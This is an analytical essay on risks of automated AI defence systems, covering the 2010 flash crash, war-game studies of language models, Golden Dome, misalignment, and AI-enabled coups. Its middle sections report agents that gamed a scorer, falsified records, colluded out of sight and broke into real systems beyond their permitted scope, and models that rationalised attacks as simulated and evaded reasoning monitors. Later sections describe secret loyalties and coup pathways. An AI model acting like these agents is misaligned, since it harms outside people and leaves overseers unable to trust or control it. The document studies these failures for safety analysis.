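Automatic responses acted faster than people could on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traces the fall to one investment fund. At 2:32 p.m. the fund's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

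High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. There were few other buyers, so they sold to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Each program followed its own rules, and together they drove the price down.

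At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers returned and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore broke the loop while the cause was still present and before anyone had identified it.

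But it covered only one market. At about 2:45, buyers of individual shares also began to disappear. The regulators soon introduced a wider safeguard, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon afterwards that some people in the business found the official explanation unconvincing. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to carry out. Whatever caused the crash, the recovery in the E-Mini began with the pause.

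All four assumptions held that afternoon. The programs could detect one another's trades, the trades looked like signs of a falling market, the responses were automatic and no person could have acted within five seconds. The crash is good evidence that such a chain can happen, but financial markets have advantages that rival states lack. The Chicago exchange had authority over everyone trading the contract and could stop them all at once, while nobody has that authority over State A and State B. A trader loses little by waiting five seconds, but if a missile defence pauses during a real attack, a city may be destroyed. An interception also cannot be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's most extreme trades.

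### War games played by language models

The programs of 2010 followed simple rules, but language models can reason about an opponent's intentions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, in a game where copies of the same model controlled eight simulated nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. These models are now several generations old.

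In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

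In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for use against military forces. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

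No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne also built in accidents, which resemble a mistaken shot. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more severe one. The side that had acted learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents that escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. In one game, Gemini reasoned that an unintended escalation had made it look more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to gain territory.

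Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 on an escalation scale of 1,000 in games without a deadline and at 900 in games with one. Payne warns that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details in those scenarios.

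There are good reasons not to treat these rates as forecasts. The scoring rewarded escalation, because territory generally shifted towards the side that took the more severe action, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne told the models that one leader was unpredictable and tolerated high risks, and in some scenarios he told them that the opportunity might not come again. No real lives or countries were at stake. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings. He also writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

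He can partly answer the complaint that the design produced the result. Under the same rules, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. The rules alone can't explain that difference, but the comparison uses only one game for each pair, and the scenarios differed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites other work in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

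The studies give State A's engineers a reason to be cautious in testing, since a model's restraint in a calm exercise is weak evidence of how it will act when it is losing and short of time. They don't measure *m* for any real defence.

### Golden Dome

The closest real counterpart to State A's shield is Golden Dome, which the United States is building. President Trump announced it in May 2025, and it is meant to protect the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. It would connect existing radars and interceptors to new satellites, including armed ones that could destroy missiles soon after launch. In March 2026, the Pentagon estimated the cost at $185 billion.

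Very little of Golden Dome existed by late 2026. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*, published by AMAC, an advocacy group that supports the project, reports two successful tests and says that work has begun on a first site at Fort Story, Virginia. The goal is a working defence by the summer of 2028.

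Funding for Golden Dome is less certain. The programme's leader warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritised its funding (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In October the Army confirmed that it had earmarked an air-defence unit for the project (Seck, 2026, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*). In November the deputy director said that a stopgap federal budget was not slowing the work, because the programme could draw on money it had already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

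Officials have described AI's role only in general terms. Edwards (2026) reports in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* that General Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, wants a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated". Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* says that senior commanders see a key role for AI in command and control. The Army also wants software to take over routine chores such as checking that clocks agree with satellite time, according to Lyons-Burt (2026) in *5 Ways Industry Is Collaborating to Develop Golden Dome*. These reports do not establish that software would fire without human approval.

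The armed satellites would leave the least time for human approval. A long-range missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and an interceptor has to reach it within that time. In the model above, 22% of false alarms were still unresolved after three minutes, and a satellite would usually have to fire sooner. A mistake could also be more provocative than one by a Patriot battery. A rocket carrying a satellite into orbit looks much like a missile at first, so the armed satellites might destroy a rival's civilian launch over the rival's own territory.

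Critics fear that a missile shield could block a rival's retaliation after an American first strike. Suppose the rival has 1,000 nuclear warheads and the shield can stop 200. If the rival attacks first, 800 get through. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 850, the rival can retaliate with only 150, and the shield can stop them all. The rival may therefore see the shield as part of a plan for a first strike, even though it is nearly useless against a full attack. It could build more missiles, prepare to launch on warning or, in a severe crisis, consider firing before it loses its missiles.

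Very few leaders would risk their country on that calculation. If 250 warheads survived instead of 150, 50 would get through, enough to destroy the largest American cities. But the rival's fear doesn't depend on Washington intending to strike. Wohrer and Fayet (2026), in *Les fausses promesses du Golden Dome*, a study from the French institute Ifri, call total protection illusory but still consider the project destabilising. Both can be true because Russia and China have to plan for what the shield might become in 20 years. Trump's claim of a success rate "very close to 100%" gives them another reason to plan for the worst.

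Supporters answer that a shield strengthens deterrence. An attacker that can't tell which missiles will get through can't count on a limited strike to achieve anything, so it would have to choose between a massive attack, which invites massive retaliation, and no attack at all. Wohrer and Fayet accept that new Russian and Chinese weapons may justify stronger regional defences. They note that Russia could fire a single long-range cruise missile as a nuclear warning shot, get past the present defences and perhaps avoid nuclear retaliation. A shield that reliably stopped one missile would remove that option.

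An American missile shield might make some false alarms less dangerous. If a satellite system showed five incoming missiles, as Stanislav Petrov's Soviet system did in 1983, a president who trusted the shield to stop five could wait before responding. But the shield could make a false alarm in Russia or China more dangerous. Leaders there would expect it to stop any missiles that survived an American first strike, so they would feel more pressure to launch before any American warhead landed.

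## When the defensive system pursues the wrong goal

Better information can correct a false alarm and repairs can fix a breakdown, but neither helps with misalignment. More accurate sensors would only make a misaligned network better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Investigators can test for this difference by correcting the system's information about its situation, changing nothing else, and seeing whether it stops. A system that stops was probably acting on a mistaken belief, while one that carries on more likely has the wrong goal. Researchers ran versions of this test in 2026, after AI models attacked real computers during experiments.

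### Three forms of misalignment

State A's developers might simply specify a bad goal, such as the goal of zero successful attacks that gives the network a reason to lock out its maintenance crews. To prevent this, the developers could have the network minimise

expected successful attacks + *c*₁ × flights disrupted + *c*₂ × maintenance visits missed + …

where each *c* is the penalty for one kind of side effect. Any side effect they forget to list still has a penalty of zero. They also have to get the sizes right. If *c*₁ is 0.001, the network will disrupt up to 999 flights to prevent one successful attack, which may be sensible for a nuclear warhead but not for a virus on an office computer.

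A network can also learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a character collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the far right. The AI had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin.

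In State A's exercises, protecting the country always meant keeping the batteries running, so a network pursuing either goal would have scored the same. When the government later agrees to a ceasefire and orders half the batteries to shut down, the network confirms that the order is genuine but keeps them running.

The hardest form to detect is good behaviour that occurs only under test. A model need not be plotting for this to happen. Training rewards good conduct where someone measures it, and a model that can recognise an exercise may learn to behave well only in exercises. (If a person plants such a disposition on purpose, it is a secret loyalty, which is a problem of capture.)

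More testing doesn't solve this. Suppose State A's testers are initially 90% sure that their model is sound, and give a 9% chance that it misbehaves openly in one exercise out of ten and a 1% chance that it behaves well only under test. A model that misbehaves openly has about a 0.003% chance of getting through 100 exercises without a fault, so after 100 clean exercises the testers can practically rule it out. But the chance that the model behaves well only under test has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, and another thousand clean exercises would leave it at about 1.1%.

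### Why a wrong goal is hard to catch in a defence

Any AI system could be misaligned. The argument that misalignment is especially dangerous in a defence has four premises:

- A defender must match the best attackers, so it has to be highly capable.
- It needs standing authority to act, because nobody can grant permission during each attack.
- It must act faster than people can review what it does.
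- Nobody can test it fully before the attack it exists for.

If all four premises are true, State A would be giving very capable software the power to use force without review, in a situation where nobody had seen it act. A wrong goal might first become visible in the middle of a war. The premises show only that State A would have few chances to discover a wrong goal in time, not that the goal will be wrong.

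New evidence about the best attackers emerged in December 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

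But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network ran automatic protection software and had no security staff or AI responding to intrusions. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test is good evidence that fixed defences can fail against such attackers, but it doesn't show how capable an active defender must be. A defender knows its own network and can disconnect any suspicious machine, so it might need only a narrower range of skills than the attacker.

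State A could give the software authority over some actions and not others. For example, it could let the software block a network connection for an hour, which is easy to undo, but not disable computers abroad. Such limits help least with interceptors, which are useless if the software isn't allowed to launch them.

The premise about speed is also strongest for interceptors, which may have to launch within seconds. If the network gradually locked out maintenance crews over several weeks, people would have plenty of time to intervene, provided someone noticed.

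### Parnas's case against missile-defence software

The premise about testing goes back to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. In June 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its battle-management computers. He had worked on software for a Navy attack aircraft and did not object to defence work in general. He explained his resignation in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

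Parnas argued that the programmers could not know how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave until the battle began, or predict which sensors and communication links would survive. No realistic rehearsal was possible, and the war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time to fix a program that went wrong.

Parnas thought that large programs become reliable only through use and repair. He recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to modify software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile shield's software would have no chance to be improved this way. He argued that nobody could ever be confident it would work, not that it was certain to fail. The United States therefore could not safely give up its nuclear weapons in exchange for the shield.

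The Eastport Study Group, another panel advising the programme, answered Parnas in December 1985. It agreed that the highly centralised designs then under discussion were a mistake, but thought that a loose network of battle stations, each able to fight largely by itself, would be feasible. Engineers could then test a few stations and infer how the whole network would perform. Parnas replied that the stations would need one another's data to track missiles and tell warheads from decoys, so engineers could not treat them as independent. Engineers cannot treat redundant AI models as independent either.

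Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as proof that a huge distributed computer system could work. But engineers had improved that network over decades of constant use, and nobody was trying to destroy it. Even so, a software fault spread among AT&T's long-distance switches in January 1990 and blocked roughly half the company's calls for nine hours. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had largely sided with Parnas, seeing a significant probability that the shield's software would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a real war.

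Today's smaller defences are in a better position because they have gone through the repeated use and repair that Parnas considered essential. Iron Dome has faced thousands of rockets, and security software deals with real intrusions every day. Their record is consistent with his objection, but suggests that it applies mainly to defences against rare, enormous attacks, like the one Drexler has in mind.

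Parnas was writing about mistakes in programs, not about goals. Programmers could at least compare the code with a written specification. Developers write the score used to train a model, but the goal the model learns from it isn't written down anywhere, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour. That makes the lack of realistic tests more serious than it was in 1985.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

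In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. There was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

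Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and while doing so some of them discovered one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days. They soon worked out what the flags were, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent most of their joint work looking for a way to fool that check. About 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared, so the flags they already had would have been enough.

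The agents divided up the work, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the group. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained records that agents had falsified, though METR found only small trials. In the reasoning METR saw, the deception was always aimed at the automated scorer, not people.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. They understood the most important fact, that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers.

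The 90% figure describes agents on a board that was largely about cheating, so it does not apply to OpenAI's agents in general. If the company had launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. But many of the others never found the board, and the share who joined would probably have been higher if they had found it.

### AISI's tests

AISI had a similar incident later that month. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them across 122 runs. To see what the models could do at their best, it gave them access to the real internet and turned off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

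In the most serious incident, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It created several false identities and used them to press the software's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on someone being vigilant.

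Badly specified instructions caused part of the problem. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI doubts that the instructions fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the agents had what they needed.

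The misconduct went on from 25 to 28 July, undetected for up to three days, until AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI then built a simulated internet and tested GPT-6 Astra there before its release, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes fake identities, false comments disputing accurate security reviews, and malicious code sent to open-source projects. Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on outside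 targets.

Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Anthropic later tested newer models in a simulation of that situation. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic also replayed AISI's July incident many times, starting partway through.

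| Test | Model | Runs with a harmful or unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, real internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| AISI, simulated internet | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic, recreated exercise | Mythos 5 | about 80% |
| | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |
| Anthropic, replays of AISI's incident | Mythos 5 | 83% |
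| | Three other models | 0–13% |

The percentages are not comparable across tests. The replays began when the agent was already well into its task, and the recreated exercise had no solution within the rules, so both were much more likely to produce misconduct than an ordinary run. The nine Mythos 5 runs in July were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts behind that later agents found and used.

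### Correcting the facts

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, it made a factual error, and its behaviour was closer to a false alarm than to misalignment. Anthropic leaned towards that explanation in July, when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The company later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

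Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after adding clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of the model were shown the same pieces of evidence without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

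*UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes a follow-up in which AISI found much the same. Its researchers repeatedly edited the summary of the work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When they asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, it often said yes and then went ahead.

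Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission, the model attacked significantly less often. Its behaviour looks more like a reckless mistake than a fixed determination to attack. An internal research model stopped on its own after realising that its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns from earlier points.

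Biased reasoning makes false alarms hard to distinguish from misalignment, because the system's goal influences its beliefs. If State A's network reasoned this way, it might classify an ambiguous radar track as hostile because that would permit the response it already favoured. Engineers investigating afterwards would find what looked like an ordinary classification error. If they added a second sensor, the network might find a reason to discount that one too.

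In these results, the models behaved badly and justified it by saying they were being tested. This is almost the reverse of behaving well under test, but it causes much the same difficulty for State A. If a model behaves differently, for better or worse, when it believes that nothing is real, an exercise is a poor guide to how it will behave in a war. The newer models in Anthropic's recreated exercise caused harm only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the result does not show what they would do with a real target.

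### Evidence that the problem is getting smaller

Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less than half as often as Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise, and they had the lowest rates of biased reasoning among its production models. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found none as serious as the four it already knew about. However, most of those transcripts came from systems without internet access, where the models could not have attacked anyone outside.

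The company also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident because it also treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. AISI's simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both findings may be right, because office work rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI asked the models to break into something and switched off the filters. State A's defence would resemble AISI's test more than office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*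 criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting independent findings that made Astra look worse, though OpenAI's longer safety document described them.

OpenAI also gives Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", but this rating concerns what the model can do, so a perfectly aligned model could receive it too.

Developers still could not predict the worst cases. Anthropic found no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release checks, because it had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Anthropic has added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

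### What carries over to a defence

Researchers had told these agents to break into computers and had not deployed any of them to defend anything. They had also removed the filters that customers' versions have and, in several cases, set tasks that the agents could not complete by permitted means. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned task, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The rates in the table therefore can't serve as estimates for State A's network. Most of the skills involved would also be irrelevant to a battery that only aims interceptors.

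State A's cyber defence is a closer match. It has to study malicious code and perhaps disable an attacker's machines, so its operators might have to turn off the same filters that the testers did. Its task may also be impossible, because no defence can keep successful attacks at zero for ever. A network ordered to do so will eventually face an attack that it can't stop by permitted means. If this happens 100 times a year and the network breaks its rules in 1% of those cases, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of breaking them at least once that year.

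OpenAI's agents joined forces even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, whereas State A connects its copies on purpose. If one copy concluded that crippling State B's radar would help, it could propose doing so to the others at once. METR's 90% figure is a reason to doubt that the other copies would act as a check.

### Defence without a unified agent

Drexler would object that all this assumes a kind of system State A doesn't need. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. State A could use separate programs to track objects, classify them, propose an interceptor and look for flaws in the proposal, with officers deciding in advance how the programs fit together. None of the programs would have the goal of protecting State A,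 so none would have a reason to lock out the maintenance crew.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against this kind of arrangement in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expected competition to favour systems that choose their own actions, because they would outperform those that only carry out narrow tasks or give advice. A defence competes mainly on speed and coordination.

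Speed is a weak objection to keeping the programs separate. Four programs that run one after another and take a tenth of a second each will finish in 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a launch that must happen within eight seconds. An officer's approval would take much longer. The need for speed is therefore a reason to take people out of the sequence, but not to merge the programs. Without people in the sequence, a badly chosen rule connecting the programs could do as much harm as a badly specified goal, though engineers could at least read the rule.

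Missile defence needs coordination. Suppose 100 missiles approach 100 batteries, each of which has one interceptor and can reach any missile. If every battery picks a target at random, the chance that none picks a particular missile is (99/100)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 37 missiles meet no interceptor. Even with 300 interceptors aimed at random, about five missiles would get through unopposed. A short program that gives each battery a different target covers all 100 missiles with 100 interceptors.

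This program directs every battery in the country, but it can only match interceptors with missiles. It might have a bad goal, for example if its score gave no weight to small towns, but it couldn't act on that goal by cutting off an officer's communications. For missile defence, Drexler's reply seems to meet the demand for coordination fairly well.

Cyber defence is harder to divide up. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. A defender investigating an unfamiliar intrusion may have to do the same, and nobody can list in advance all the actions it might need. Drexler could still break the work into short jobs, restrict what each program can reach and have another program check the results. But a service that can investigate anything and write any repair has much of an agent's freedom, even if it stops after an hour.

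The ExploitGym agents were also meant to be separate workers with limited tasks, but they found one another, divided up the work and became something like the unified agent that Drexler wants to avoid. He could fairly reply that they were nothing like his services, because they were general-purpose models that worked persistently for days and the barriers between them leaked. His design survives the objection, but it becomes harder to carry out. State A would have to buy many specialised programs and keep them properly apart, when a single general model might do all the jobs sooner and for less money. Its generals have already chosen a single model once, when they put the same one in all 1,000 batteries.

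## Seizure by insiders

The people who run a perfectly aligned network can still turn it against their own country. Governments have always had this problem with armies, because a force strong enough to protect a state may also be strong enough to take it over. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

Suppose State A's top general values seizing power at 100, loyal service at 20, and a failed coup, which would leave him dead or in prison, at 0. A coup with probability *p* of success is worth 100*p* to him, so he prefers it to loyal service once *p* exceeds 20%. The government could raise that threshold to 40% by making loyal service worth 40 to him. It could also keep the army too weak for a coup to succeed, but then the army might be too weak to defend the country.

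*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models the choice facing a small ruling elite that builds a strong army. The elite can make enough concessions to keep the army obedient, or concede less and risk a military takeover. The 2008 working version mentions high wages and favourable policies as concessions. The danger continues if the country becomes a democracy. The new government no longer needs a well-paid army to hold down the population and can't convincingly promise to keep paying for one, so the generals have a reason to seize power before the government reforms the army.

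McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, doubt that last step. A government can't disband an army overnight, so the threat of a coup gives it good reason to keep paying its soldiers. They also think the usual statement of the dilemma leaves out the enemy.

### How an enemy can keep an army loyal

A general who seizes power still has to deal with the enemy his army was built to fight. Suppose his coup has a 75% chance of success and costs him 20 whether it succeeds or not. Let *w* be the chance that the army then defeats the enemy, without which he keeps nothing. The coup is worth 75*w* − 20 and loyalty is worth 20*w*:

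| Chance of defeating the enemy | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 20 |
| 60% | 25 | 12 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6 |

Loyalty becomes the better choice when *w* falls below about 36%. A stronger enemy makes both power and loyal service worth less, but the coup still subtracts the same amount from the general's payoff, so eventually the extra gain from power is too small to make up for it. If the coup subtracted nothing, the enemy's strength would not affect the choice, because 75*w* is always more than 20*w*. In this example, the general stays loyal only when his army will probably lose.

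McMahon and Slantchev's general condition for loyalty is

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)],

where *T* is the enemy's strength, *s* is the army's strength, *b* is the value of loyal service and *c* is the cost of a coup. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1, and holding power is worth 1. With *s* = 3 and *b* = *c* = 0.2, as in the example, *T* must be at least 5.25, which makes the enemy 1.75 times as strong as the army.

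In their model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup, if necessary by giving the army less than it needs. The ruler is at risk when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. If she underestimates the threat, the army stays loyal but is too weak. If she overestimates it, she may hand a strong army to a general who knows that the enemy is weak. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat causes coups, not the threat itself. Other researchers have found that coups are rarer during wars and crises, which fits the model, but this may be because an army at the front has fewer opportunities to seize the capital.

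State A's government gets most of its information about the threat from the defence network. The people who run the network see the data first and could exaggerate the danger to get more money and authority.

### Replacing soldiers with software

Soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army may decline to defend a dictator against an uprising. Soldiers' reluctance to act can also defeat a coup.

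On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they declared a state of emergency. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, who together commanded most of the country's armed forces. They sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and thousands of supporters gathered at the parliament building. The KGB's elite assault unit prepared to storm the building, but its officers were unwilling to go ahead. Several army commanders wavered or sided with Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. Accounts differ on whether the plotters gave a final order to attack, and some officers had reason to exaggerate their defiance afterwards.

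The defence minister could issue orders through the normal chain of command, but he couldn't make people carry them out. Software that checked only whether an order came from him would have executed it.

Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each commander independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only about 11%. If ten copies of one model replace the commanders, and the model has an 80% chance of accepting the order, the chance that all ten obey is close to 80%, because identical copies will usually respond alike. Real commanders watch one another, and doubters may join a coup that seems sure to win, so 11% is probably too low. But someone with a private copy of the model could also test an order on it first, without the risk of exposure that comes with sounding out commanders.

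Software doesn't need wages or favourable policies either, so the bargain that Acemoglu and colleagues describe no longer applies to the force itself. Its loyalty depends on whoever controls its instructions, training and updates. That control might also greatly reduce the cost of a coup, so the enemy would do less to deter a plotter. If the cost in the example fell from 20 to 2, the plotter would do better to stay loyal only when the chance of defeating the enemy was below about 4%.

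### Three ways to control the network

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which was well beyond what existed when the report came out. It identifies three conditions that would make such a coup more likely: AI that is loyal to an institution's leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

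The leader may control the system openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. State A's developers could make the same mistake. The president might then declare that the opposition's messages are part of a foreign cyberattack and order the network to block them. Nobody would have to break into the network, and no officer could refuse the order, because the cyber defences act without human approval.

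If the network's AI had a secret loyalty, the defence ministry wouldn't know who controlled the network. Suppose AI systems do most of the research at State A's supplier, and the chief executive orders them to make the next model loyal to him. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. The ministry tests each version, finds nothing wrong and lets the update channel deliver it to all 1,000 batteries. Forethought considers company executives the most likely people to plant such a loyalty, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign intelligence service might also do so. Forethought concedes that in 2025 this would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed, but a company that used AI for the work might have few colleagues left to notice.

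Exclusive access gives a few people much better AI than everyone else has. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. State A's supplier might use its newest model to find weaknesses in the network that the ministry's older tools would miss, or to hide a loyalty from the ministry's auditors. Forethought also imagines plotters who take over an AI adviser and have it tell every officer that the coup already has broad support. All of State A's officers rely on one model for information about events, so the lie would reach them all at once, with little else to check it against.

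The network can't arrest ministers or occupy a parliament, so its controller would still need some people or robots on the ground. But Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An air-defence network could stop loyal troops from flying to the capital, and the cyber defences could cut their communications.

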